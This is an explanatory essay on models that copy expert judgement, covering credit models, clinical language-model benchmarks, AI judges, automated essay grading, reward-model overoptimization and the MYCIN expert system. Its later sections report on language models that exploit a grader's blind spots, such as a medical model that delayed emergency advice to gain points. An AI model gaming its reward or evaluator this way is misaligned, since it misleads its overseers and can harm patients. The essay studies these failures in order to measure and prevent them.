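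Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that lenders' incentives are the whole explanation. They found similar failures in mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including years when lenders sold hardly any loans through the kind of securities that Rajan and colleagues studied. A model fitted to house-purchase loans from 2006 predicted 37 percent too few defaults among those from 2007, while one fitted to the 2007 loans predicted 47 percent too many among those from 2006. Even with the actual later house prices, interest rates and unemployment, the model fitted to 2006 loans predicted 12 percent too few defaults for 2007. A random forest, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees, was usually less accurate than the ordinary regression. Fitting the models to data from both good and bad years made the regression more stable but hardly helped the random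 forest.

These figures compare the predicted and actual number of defaults. A model can get the total badly wrong and still rank borrowers well, which may be enough for a bank that only wants to pick the safest applicants, but not for setting interest rates or reserves. A model that copies expert rankings, like those at Bank of Scotland, doesn't estimate the overall default rate, so that estimate has to come from another source that accounts for the change.

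### How a copy leaves the range by itself

A copy's own mistakes can also produce unfamiliar situations when it makes a series of decisions about the same case. Suppose a copy is fitted to the records of an officer who manages struggling firms' overdrafts month by month. In its third month of managing one firm's overdraft, the copy wrongly refuses an extension and the firm misses its payroll. The officer never let a firm get into that position, so her records contain no example of what to do next. The copy is now more likely to make another mistake, which would take the firm further from anything in the records.

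In 2010 the computer scientists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how fast such errors can accumulate. Let the copy err with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the expert has been in. In the worst case, after its first mistake it gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1 wrong steps out of T, and its probability is at most ε. Adding up over all steps gives

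expected errors ≤ ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

The total can thus grow with T², the square of the number of steps. If an error rate of ε held in every situation the copy got into, the total would be only εT. With an error rate of 1 percent and 10 steps, the worst case is about 0.5 wrong steps, against 0.1. With 50 steps it is about 11, against 0.5. (The formula gives 12.75 for 50 steps, slightly too high because it ignores that a first mistake can happen only once.)

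Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy in 2011. The builders let the copy act, record the situations it encounters, ask the expert what she would do in each, and refit the copy to the enlarged data. Repeating this reduces the growth from T² to T, as long as the expert can recover from a single mistake with limited harm. Language-model developers now use the same idea when they have a stronger model correct a weaker one's text. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved in 2024 that even a copy trained only on recorded cases need not get worse as T grows, given a suitable training objective and a limit on the total harm its mistakes can do.

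The remedy makes the copy agree with the expert in more cases, but her track record still doesn't cover those cases. If she has never dealt with a firm that missed its payroll, nobody knows whether her advice about one is any good.

Clinical language models face a related problem when they have to gather information before they decide. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* tested 32 models that could request one item of information per turn. On average they scored 67 percent on diagnosis, 59 percent on treatment and 44 percent on weighing alternative diagnoses. Models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate overall (r = .69). This could be because some models settle on a diagnosis too soon, stop asking, and then choose a treatment from a file that a careful doctor would consider incomplete. But this is a correlation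 between models, and the better ones may both ask more and reason better.

### Altered cases in medicine

Language models score close to 100 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that such a score can come from reasoning or from recognising patterns in the training data. Reasoning should work better than pattern recognition on unfamiliar cases, so researchers alter questions that models can answer.

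*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that a final score does not show whether a model's explanation would survive a rewording with the same clinical meaning, or whether irrelevant details would change its recommendation. *MedEinst* (2026) tests changes that should alter the answer. It uses counterfactual cases to look for the Einstellung effect, the tendency to apply a familiar solution when a problem needs a different one. Leading models had high accuracy on the baseline cases but remained "severely susceptible to statistical shortcuts", tending to give the familiar answer even when details of the case called for another. The study leaves rare diseases and patients with several complex conditions largely unexplored, and these are the cases where a model that copies ordinary practice would have the least guidance.

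*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, diagnosed hospital patients and explained their reasoning. The diagnosis and reasoning scores differed by less than 3 points in all 3,033 combinations of case and model, which the paper says rules out superficial pattern matching.

That inference is too strong. An explanation scored well if it matched the reasoning of an expert panel, so a model that had learned which arguments usually accompany which diagnosis would do well on both scores. A wrong diagnosis would also tend to lower both scores, because its justification would be unlikely to match the panel's. The information-seeking study found a gap of 23 percentage points between naming the diagnosis and weighing the alternatives. The inpatient results are good evidence that the models can handle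 ordinary hospital cases and justify their answers as doctors would. Testing whether the justification drives the answer requires changing a fact the justification relies on and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

### Knowing when to abstain

A model would be safe to use much more widely if it detected unfamiliar cases and passed them to a person. A few lines of code can flag an income outside the recorded range, but if the meaning of a cue has changed, nothing in the application will show it. Cases that combine familiar facts in unfamiliar ways fall between these extremes, and to detect them the model has to estimate its own uncertainty.

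*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested this by giving models the option to abstain on original and altered medical questions. Phi-4, a small open model, answered 55 percent of the original questions correctly and 44 percent of the altered ones. It abstained on 1.4 percent of the original questions and 3.9 percent of the altered ones. Worked examples in the prompt raised its abstention rate on altered questions to 9.9 percent, still far below the share it got wrong. Several other models never abstained.

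Phi-4's probabilities did reflect some added uncertainty on the altered questions. The researchers used them to build a prediction set for each question, a list of answers long enough to include the right one with a chosen probability. When the model had the option to abstain, the average set grew from 4.2 answers on the original questions to 5.1 on the altered ones. A hospital could call a doctor when the list is long, even if the model gives a definite answer. But researchers calibrate the length of these lists on questions with known answers, and the chosen probability is guaranteed only for new questions of the same kind. The list may be too short for an unfamiliar kind of case.

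Abstaining whenever information is missing would be no better. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests whether models recognize when they have enough information to settle a question, using clinical scores such as CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke. Heart failure, high blood pressure and an age of 75 or more each add one point. Suppose a clinic treats patients who have at least two points. A patient with heart failure and high blood pressure qualifies, so the doctor doesn't need to know her age. A patient whose only risk factor in the score, age aside, is high blood pressure qualifies only if she is 75 or older, so the doctor has to ask.

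Models that copy experts have particular difficulty abstaining, because builders usually fit them to definite verdicts. When an officer refers a strange application to a colleague, she leaves no score, so the case drops out and the training data has no examples of an expert declining to judge. Builders could record these referrals and include "refer" among the verdicts the model copies.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared how physicians and language models used the option to abstain when grading answers to clinical questions. The instructions told graders to abstain if they lacked the expertise for a confident judgement, and physicians did so more often as the questions got harder. The models rarely abstained, so their wrong grades often came with no signal that a physician should check them.

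The study points out that a higher abstention rate would not be enough by itself, because the model also has to abstain on the cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a model would make 100 errors in 1,000 cases and passes 200 of the cases to a physician. If it picks the 200 no better than chance, they will include about 20 of the errors, and 10 percent of the remaining 800 will still be wrong. If they include 60 of the errors, the error rate on the rest falls to 5 percent. The abstention rate is the same either way, so a hospital can tell the difference only by having someone establish the right answers, including for cases the model answered itself.

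## AI judges trained to agree with expert evaluators

An AI judge is a language model that grades answers in place of an expert, such as a physician. Developers build judges because AI systems now write far more than experts can read. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one company's software drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week. Developers fit a judge to the grades that expert evaluators give, so it copies those experts. But no later event may ever show whether a judge was right to grade a news summary as neutral, whereas a lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. A judge's grades can also change the work it grades, because the person or model writing the answers can learn what earns a high grade.

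### How builders make a judge

Suppose the bank has a chatbot that explains loans to customers, and it wants an AI judge to check the answers. Senior officers first explain what is good or bad about each of a set of sample answers. The builders turn these explanations into written standards, such as that an answer must give the total cost of the loan. Other officers then grade a few hundred answers by these standards without seeing each other's grades, and a senior officer settles any disagreements to produce a reference set. Engineers give the standards to a language model, compare its grades with the reference set, and revise the model's instructions where the two differ most, until agreement stops improving.

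*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that builds such judges and employs all the paper's authors, uses this procedure. Its first judges grade AI models' answers to questions about the news. The company interviewed experts in fields such as intelligence, journalism and law about particular AI-written answers, and wrote standards for source quality, accuracy and neutrality. The source-quality judge assigns each cited source to one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flags state-controlled outlets. The experts devised a formula that turns these labels into a score from 0 to 100.

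Engineers who keep revising a judge's instructions to match a reference set can overfit them to quirks of that set. Forum AI therefore tested the source-quality judge on about 150 sources it had not used for tuning. The experts who labelled these sources had not helped write the standards.

### Forum AI's two tests

The company first checks whether experts can apply the standards consistently. It measures this with Krippendorff's alpha:

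α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two experts each flag one source in six as state-controlled. If they flagged sources at random, they would disagree on 28 percent of them (2 × 1/6 × 5/6). An α of .69 means they disagree 31 percent as often as that, or on about 9 percent of sources. Forum AI aims for an α of at least .67.

It then checks whether the judge gives the labels that the experts settled on, using a measure called F1:

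F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the state-control flag, precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of state-controlled sources that the judge flags. The target is an F1 above .70.

| Label | Two experts with each other (α) | Judge with the experts' final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | .83 | .81 |
| State-controlled or not | .69 | .97 |
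| Neutral or not | .72 | .86 |
| Political lean | .65 | .79 |

The judge reaches its target on all four labels, while the experts fall just short of theirs on political lean. The two columns are not directly comparable, because α subtracts the agreement expected by chance and F1 does not. The F1 of .97 for state control averages over flagged and unflagged sources, weighted by how common each is. Most outlets are not state-controlled, so the judge can score .97 while finding fewer than 97 percent of those that are. The other averages that Goldfarb and colleagues report are consistent with a judge that raised no false alarms but missed about one state-controlled outlet in six.

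The judge is much weaker on whole answers. Its rankings had a correlation with the experts' rankings of .76 for individual sources but only .37 for whole answers. If the scores follow bell curves, the judge and the experts would agree on the better of two random sources 78 percent of the time, but on the better-sourced of two random answers only 63 percent. An answer's score is the average over its sources, so many answers probably have similar scores, and a small error can change their order. Someone comparing two AI models could average hundreds of answers from each, which would cancel random errors but not any tendency by the judge to mark down one model's style of sourcing.

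Goldfarb and colleagues also had two AI coding agents write their own standards without expert help. On identifying bad sources, the expert-guided judge's chance-corrected agreement with the experts was .79, compared with .30 and .03 for the agents' systems. The researchers conclude that a capable model can't recover expert standards on its own. But the comparison favours their judge, because the experts' standards define what counts as a bad source. Anyone who had never seen those definitions would have trouble reproducing them, whether or not they are good.

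Cases where two judges agree cannot show which judge is better. For this reason, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) selects tasks where its two judges disagree and asks people to rank the work without telling them which AI model produced it.

Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth, and that an equally qualified panel might have set different targets. They cite Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition to support using experts, but an analyst who misjudges whether an article is neutral may never get the corrective feedback those conditions require. They also argue that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products. By the same reasoning, someone other than Forum AI should test its judges. That will be difficult because the company keeps its test questions secret to stop AI developers from tuning their models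 to them.

### Research proposals on which experts disagree

Experts agreed fairly well about news sources, but they find it much harder to judge whether one proposal for AI safety research is better than another. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI judges on that question. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs.

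Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from the other pair shared that preference 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, the figure was 49 percent overall, but 68 percent when the first researcher was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident preferences in which the two scores differed by at least 2 points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that other researchers agreed with the label 77 percent of the time. A more common measure, which covers only 50 of those pairs, gives 83 percent.

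Even a judge that always picked the better proposal would score below 100 percent on this test, because the researchers' labels contain mistakes. If each researcher picks the better proposal with probability q, and their errors are independent, two researchers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This equals .77 when q is about .87, so a perfect judge would match about 87 percent of the labels.

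The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 percent. That is weak evidence of any ability, because if all 19 had been guessing independently, the luckiest would probably have scored about 60 percent too. Fable 5 did score higher with the most reasoning (60 percent) than with the least (48 percent), which suggests some ability, but with only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points in either direction.

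The models failed partly because they often focused on how well each proposal answered the question it was written for, which the grading instructions told them not to do. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall accuracy was 60 percent, so it must have been right on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

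The human labels may only be first impressions. Working alone, the researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and then they had another hour to discuss them. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* wrote that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which discussion can correct. In 23 percent, they had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would work, which an experiment might settle. In another 21 percent, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. No experiment would settle a difference in priorities, so an AI judge can only reflect those of the people it copies.

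*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that AI judges could give research proposals scores close to a human panel's average and still rank them differently. For example, if a panel's scores run from 2.5 to 3.5, a judge that gives every proposal a 3 is never off by more than half a point but can't rank them. The AI judges came closest to people on clarity and detail, and differed more on novelty and feasibility. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared AI judges with scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses and found that the judges' preferences depended strongly on the order of the hypotheses and the wording of the question.

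### Unsound ideas and a harsher prompt

A judge can also be too lenient. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and kept only each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, without the results. They labeled each plan sound or unsound based on the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers had given the full paper. Twelve language models then judged whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis.

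With an ordinary prompt, the models approved most of the unsound plans. Ho and colleagues then told them to reject any plan that was not clearly strong and well justified.

| Prompt | Unsound plans approved | Sound plans approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 91.8% | 17.8 points |
| Harsher | 19.9% | 36.2% | 16.3 points |

The difference between the approval rates for sound and unsound plans shows how well the models distinguish the two. On average, the harsher prompt hardly changed this difference. It made the models reject more plans of both kinds, so false approvals fell but false rejections rose. The effect varied by model. Claude Opus 4.6's difference rose from 25 to 39 points, while GPT-5.4's fell from 39 to zero because it rejected every plan. A laboratory that wants a stricter judge therefore needs to test each new prompt on plans with known labels.

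The conference reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their view of the methods. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans from the same text the models saw. With the ordinary prompt, the models approved 65 percent of the plans these researchers rejected. The researchers approved 58 percent of the plans the reviewers had scored as sound and 8 percent of those they had scored as unsound, a difference of 50 points. The best model's difference on the same plans was 38 points.

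The models could detect an obvious flaw. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound plans so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 percent to 1 percent. Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones they tested, but may not judge research better. Two of the newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance on TASTE.

### Judging research by its results

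A judge of research ideas is only useful if the experts it copies can tell which ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues compared experts with an AI system at predicting which of two ideas would score higher on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9 percent of the time, so a judge that agreed perfectly with them would have done no better than guessing. The system, built on a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the results of earlier research, was right 64.4 percent of the time.

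Experts also rate ideas differently once they see results. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had researchers carry out ideas written by people and by a language model, and other experts reviewed the finished projects. Scores fell more from their original level for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. An AI judge trained on reviews of the proposals would have learned to overrate the model's ideas.

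*TasteVal* (2026) scores research taste by experimental results instead of expert opinion. A model or a person designs the experiments, and the same coding model runs them under the same compute and time limits. For the human baseline, 24 researchers with relevant experience first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. At least two attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. The best model still beat this baseline.

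So a model may design experiments well even if it predicts experts' preferences poorly, as models did on TASTE. But the two benchmarks cover different work. TasteVal can include only questions that an experiment can answer within a fixed budget, whereas the value of many AI safety proposals depends on risks from future systems, for which there are no results yet.

Scoring forecasts against experiments is also difficult because a model may have read the published results, and unpublished results are scarce. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's Bio-Probe test, in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. With only 21 cases, the measured accuracy of a forecaster who is right 70 percent of the time has a standard error of 10 percentage points. *TastyBench*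 instead tested whether models could predict how quickly papers gather citations. The models did badly, but the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of whether a project was a good choice. A paper can gather citations because its topic is fashionable, so they may be a poor proxy for its value, as cost was for medical need.

### Essays written for the grader

An AI judge that agrees closely with experts can still fail once people start writing to score well with it. A student who knows how a program grades essays can tailor an essay to it, whereas a tumour's appearance does not depend on the grade a model gives it.

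Automated essay scoring dates from the 1960s. Its builders fitted formulas to human graders' scores using features a computer could count, such as essay length and word length. On ordinary essays, the better programs agree with a human grader about as often as two human graders agree with each other. Good writers tend to write more and know rarer words, so these features predict quality among essays written for human readers. But a student can add length and rare words without improving the argument.

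In 2001, researchers at Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE admissions test, invited people to fool its essay-grading program, e-rater. Their report, *Stumping E-Rater*, describes an entrant who got the top score by repeating the same few paragraphs many times. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built Babel, a program that takes up to three keywords and generates grammatical nonsense full of long words. One commercial grading program gave a Babel essay on privacy 5.4 points out of 6. Researchers at Educational Testing Service later developed a filter that detects Babel essays, but it may not work on nonsense from other programs.

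The builders had not tested the programs on essays like these, which people wrote because programs were doing the grading. A builder who measured agreement on a million ordinary essays would have had no warning, because the students who wrote them weren't trying to fool the program.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Training a language model can exploit a judge's weaknesses without anyone intending it. Developers often use a reward model, fitted to people's preferences, to score answers, and then train the language model to earn higher scores. If the reward model overrates long answers, the language model's answers will get longer.

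In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human graders because asking people to grade every answer would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models to copy its preferences and chose answers that scored highly on these copies. As they selected more strongly for high scores, the scores from the copies kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

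In the simplest version, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that the copy scores highest. The researchers measured how far this moves the answers from the model's usual ones by a distance d:

d = √[ln n − (n − 1)/n]

The gain in true quality, as graded by the large model, then followed a curve of the form

gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here a describes how well the copy's score tracks quality at first, and b how quickly the relation breaks down. The gain is largest at d = a/2b and is back to zero at d = a/b. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, for example, the curve gives:

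| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few answers, and past 150 answers the chosen answer gets worse. The copy's scores keep improving after that point, so a developer who sees only those scores can't tell where quality peaks. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models reached higher peaks.

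The curve shows only the damage that the large model could detect, so it leaves out any mistakes the large model shared with its copies. Researchers have since found similar failures with judges that apply written standards, including in medicine.

### Clinical judges as training signals

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and writes the note. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine a note that leaves out the doctor's advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the AI judge's standards don't cover follow-up instructions, the note passes. Telling the judge to check for completeness may not help. In a study they cite, eight judge designs were good at detecting added or altered facts, but only slightly better than chance at telling an intact note from the same note with one fact removed.

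The judge's occasional failure to notice an omission matters more when the hospital uses the judge's scores to change the scribe. Suppose the hospital tries 50 versions of the scribe's prompt and keeps the one with the highest scores. A version that drops follow-up instructions scores no lower, and may score higher if its shorter notes contain fewer other errors. The hospital can therefore make omissions more common without retraining any model. Abou Mrad and colleagues say that a judge used this way has become part of the intervention it was built to measure.

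In two studies, training against medical standards went wrong. In one, judges that used the standards preferred the trained model, but judges without them rated its answers lower for factual correctness. In the other, the reward added up points for separate items, so the model could delay the decisive instruction, such as to call emergency services, and recover the lost points by adding other advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's on physicians' criteria held back from training. Neither study measured harm to patients, and much of the evidence on training against judges comes from preprints.

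An AI judge that copied human preferences perfectly could still reward models with substantial rates of safety failures. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found such rates in some of the clinical models that people most often preferred in blinded comparisons.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports results from an AI judge, physicians and patients in one study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some of the clinicians had a tool, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that warned them of possible errors.

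| Who assessed the care | Difference when clinicians had the tool |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, as judge | 19% fewer diagnostic and 22% fewer treatment errors |
| Independent physicians | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Patients, by telephone | 3.8% not feeling better, compared with 4.3% |

The difference in patients' reports was not statistically significant. The judge may have found larger improvements because the same developer built both the judge and the tool around the same idea of a good medical record. But the physicians may also have graded less consistently, and inconsistent grading makes a real difference look smaller. The patients' reports are too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

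To keep such questions answerable, Abou Mrad and colleagues want anyone who uses a judge's scores to change a clinical system to test the change without that judge. Clinicians should compare the old and new versions, without knowing which is which, on sealed cases that nobody used in development. Once the results guide revisions, the cases are no longer a fair test, because developers can fit the system to them.

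They propose a stricter comparison for claims that a judge's labels can replace clinicians' labels in training. Two scribes start from the same base model and learn from the same visits, with the same number of labels, training method and computing power, but one learns from the judge's labels and the other from clinicians' labels. Before the test, the researchers decide how much worse the first scribe may be. For example, they might allow it to omit an important instruction in at most 1 percent more of its notes. Abou Mrad and colleagues found no study of clinical models trained on judges' scores that had used independent clinical measures to isolate the effect of the labels' source in this way.

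The comparison would show whether the judge's labels are as good as the clinicians', label for label. A hospital would use a judge because it can label 100,000 notes for the price of a few thousand labelled by clinicians, so the hospital would also want to compare the two at equal cost. Like any test that the same profession grades, the comparison would miss omissions that both the labelling and the reviewing clinicians overlook.

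## Copying the reasoning instead of the verdict

A loan officer who has never assessed a restaurant loan has still read hundreds of accounts and leases, and has often calculated how far a firm's sales could fall before it missed a payment. A bank could build a model that copies these steps instead of her verdicts, then use it on restaurants. If every step is reliable, the conclusion might be too, even though nobody has tested the officer or the model on restaurant loans. Several proposals for supervising AI systems that know more than people do rely on this argument.

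### From reliable steps to a reliable conclusion

The argument needs three premises:

1. The new case breaks down into steps of kinds that experts already do reliably.
2. The model performs each step as the experts would.
3. The method of combining the steps is sound, and no necessary step is missing.

If all three are true, the conclusion deserves trust even where no expert has a track record on whole cases. People often accept such arguments. Ought (2022), a research organisation that built the AI research assistant Elicit, gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, and it did work. Archaeologists likewise trust their dates for the first stone tools because they can reason about the age of the surrounding sediment, even though they can't observe the tools being made.

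Any of the argument's premises could fail for the restaurant loan. Perhaps no officer has ever estimated how long a restaurant will stay fashionable, so that step would have no track record. The model might misread a lease that the officer would have read correctly. Or it might perform every step correctly and still recommend a bad loan, because nobody thought to ask whether the licence to sell alcohol passes to the new owner.

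Even a familiar step can be used on material it hasn't been tested on. An officer who reads accounts well may have learned to do so on firms whose customers pay by invoice, but a restaurant takes much of its money in cash. The bank therefore needs a track record for each step on the kind of material in the new case.

### A hundred steps at 99 percent

Suppose an assessment takes n steps, each step is independently right with probability p, and any error makes the conclusion wrong. The conclusion is then right with probability pⁿ.

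| Accuracy of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To be right 90 percent of the time after 100 steps, the model can make only about one error in 950 steps. Showing that it is this accurate takes about 3,000 scored steps in a row without an error, which would put the error rate below about 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95 percent confidence.

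Not every error changes the conclusion, however. If only one in ten does, 100 steps at 99 percent accuracy give a right conclusion 90 percent of the time. Checking also helps. If a second officer reviews each step, catches 90 percent of the errors and introduces none, the error rate per step falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the conclusion is again right 90 percent of the time. If three officers instead perform each step separately and the majority decides, a step goes wrong only about 3 times in 10,000, and the conclusion is right 97 percent of the time.

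These figures assume that the officers do not share their errors. Suppose half of the errors come from something they all learned wrongly, so that no colleague can detect them:

| Arrangement | No shared errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| One officer, no check | 37% | 37% |
| A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors that colleagues can detect | 90% | 58% |
| Majority of three | 97% | 60% |

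However many reviewers there are, the right-hand column cannot exceed 61 percent (0.995 to the power of 100). A shared error rate of half a percent would hardly matter in a single judgement, but in a long chain the error can occur at every step.

### MYCIN's rules

MYCIN, a program built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections, was an early attempt to copy experts' reasoning. It had about 450 rules of the form "if these findings are present, then there is this much evidence for that organism", and about 1,000 further facts in tables. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls turning an expert's knowledge into such a program "knowledge engineering".

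The builders found that specialists could correct rules much more easily than state them in the abstract. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the builders' book on the project, the first version of a rule was often too general. The team ran the program on a patient's case, and a specialist who disagreed with its conclusion looked for the rule at fault. When specialists used different concepts, the team had no method for reaching a consensus. Its best solution was to put one person, the knowledge base "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

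For each rule, the builders also asked how much more strongly the specialist would believe the conclusion h after learning the evidence e. They recorded the answer as a certainty factor, which for supporting evidence is roughly

CF = [P(h|e) − P(h)] / [1 − P(h)]

If a finding raises the probability of an infection from 20 to 60 percent, the factor is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. In practice the factors also reflected the danger of leaving an organism untreated. Specialists needed only four or five levels of strength, and small changes in the factors made little difference, much as Dawes found for the weights in linear models.

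MYCIN's builders knew that some rules and some data would be wrong, and they relied mainly on redundancy for protection. A high fever and a high white cell count both indicate a severe infection, so MYCIN could reach the right conclusion even if one of them was missing or mistaken. But with redundant rules, MYCIN could also count the same evidence twice. It combined two supporting factors x and y as x + y(1 − x), so two rules with factors of 0.6 gave 0.84. If both rules rested on the same underlying fact, the total should have stayed at 0.6. Nothing in the program prevented this, so the physicians who wrote and reviewed the rules had to notice the overlap.

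### Ten patients with meningitis

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford, two less senior doctors and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment the patients had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

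| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most raters accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

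MYCIN's lead of two ratings out of 80 over the highest-rated specialist is too small to mean much, but a program built from specialists' stated rules had at least equalled specialists. The ratings measure agreement with other experts, who often disagreed among themselves. The last column is closer to measuring an outcome, because laboratories later identified the organism. Five of the seven misses across all prescribers came from a single patient with tuberculous meningitis. Yu and colleagues point out that a rare disease stays in a program once somebody has entered it, so part of MYCIN's advantage was probably consistency.

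The treating doctors also missed nothing, but they did so by giving several broad antibiotics at once. In six of the eight cases where they prescribed two or three drugs, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN prescribed more selectively, and some raters disapproved. In all three cases where it did not get approval from a majority of raters, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many raters wanted a second drug or a different combination.

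### Why MYCIN was brittle

The evaluation shows that copied rules can work inside the tested range. Outside it, MYCIN had trouble with the third premise. The computer scientist John McCarthy found that it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but McCarthy (1996) observes that the patient would probably die of cholera long before that. The step from cholera to tetracycline was correct, but MYCIN had no rule about replacing the fluid the patient was losing, which any doctor would have known to do. McCarthy also told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and the program accepted it.

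The rules also left out the reasons behind them. One rule advised against tetracycline for young children, because the drug can permanently stain growing teeth. A doctor who knows this can decide that stained teeth are acceptable if the child might otherwise die. A program that has only the rule can't make that judgement unless somebody foresaw the situation. *Major Lessons from This Work* says that MYCIN generally did not distinguish a chance association from a causal link or a definition, although these differ greatly in how well they hold in new cases. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that making such background knowledge explicit would make a system easier to understand and modify.

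The Stanford team stopped developing the infection rules in 1978 and never tested MYCIN on hospital wards, partly because the program was brittle and partly because it required doctors to type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Models that learn from data have since replaced most systems of this kind. Language models can give common-sense advice, such as mentioning fluids for cholera, but developers can no longer read the rules that produce an answer.

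### Thousands of rules for one set of decisions

If experts cannot state all their rules, a builder might try to infer them from the experts' decisions, but many rules can produce the same decisions. Suppose the bank's files contain five yes-or-no cues, which allow 32 kinds of applicant, and the officer's decisions cover 20 of them. A rule can match her on those 20 and give either verdict on each of the other 12. So 4,096 (2¹²) different rules fit her record perfectly, and they disagree only on the 12 kinds she has not judged, which are the ones the bank needs a rule for.

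Preferring simple rules helps to choose among them, but it doesn't always single one out. If every applicant with high debt in the record had also missed a payment, "refuse for high debt" and "refuse for missed payments" could both fit the experts' decisions, and they are equally simple.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, describe this problem in a system meant to learn a professional's method by observing her work. They write that any finite set of observations is compatible with many models of the world. In their pilot, a language model scored the system's answers on six qualities, such as how well they reflected the expert's method and whether they offered a realistic next step. The average score was .957 on familiar topics. On a new topic, the answers still reflected the expert's method and style, but they scored only .770 for offering a realistic next step and .870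 for staying within safe limits. A different way of generating answers recovered most of the loss. Weber and Taneja used only 40 to 60 prompts in each of the pilot's two parts and reported no human ratings, but their results illustrate the danger that a copy can keep sounding like the expert after its advice has become worse.

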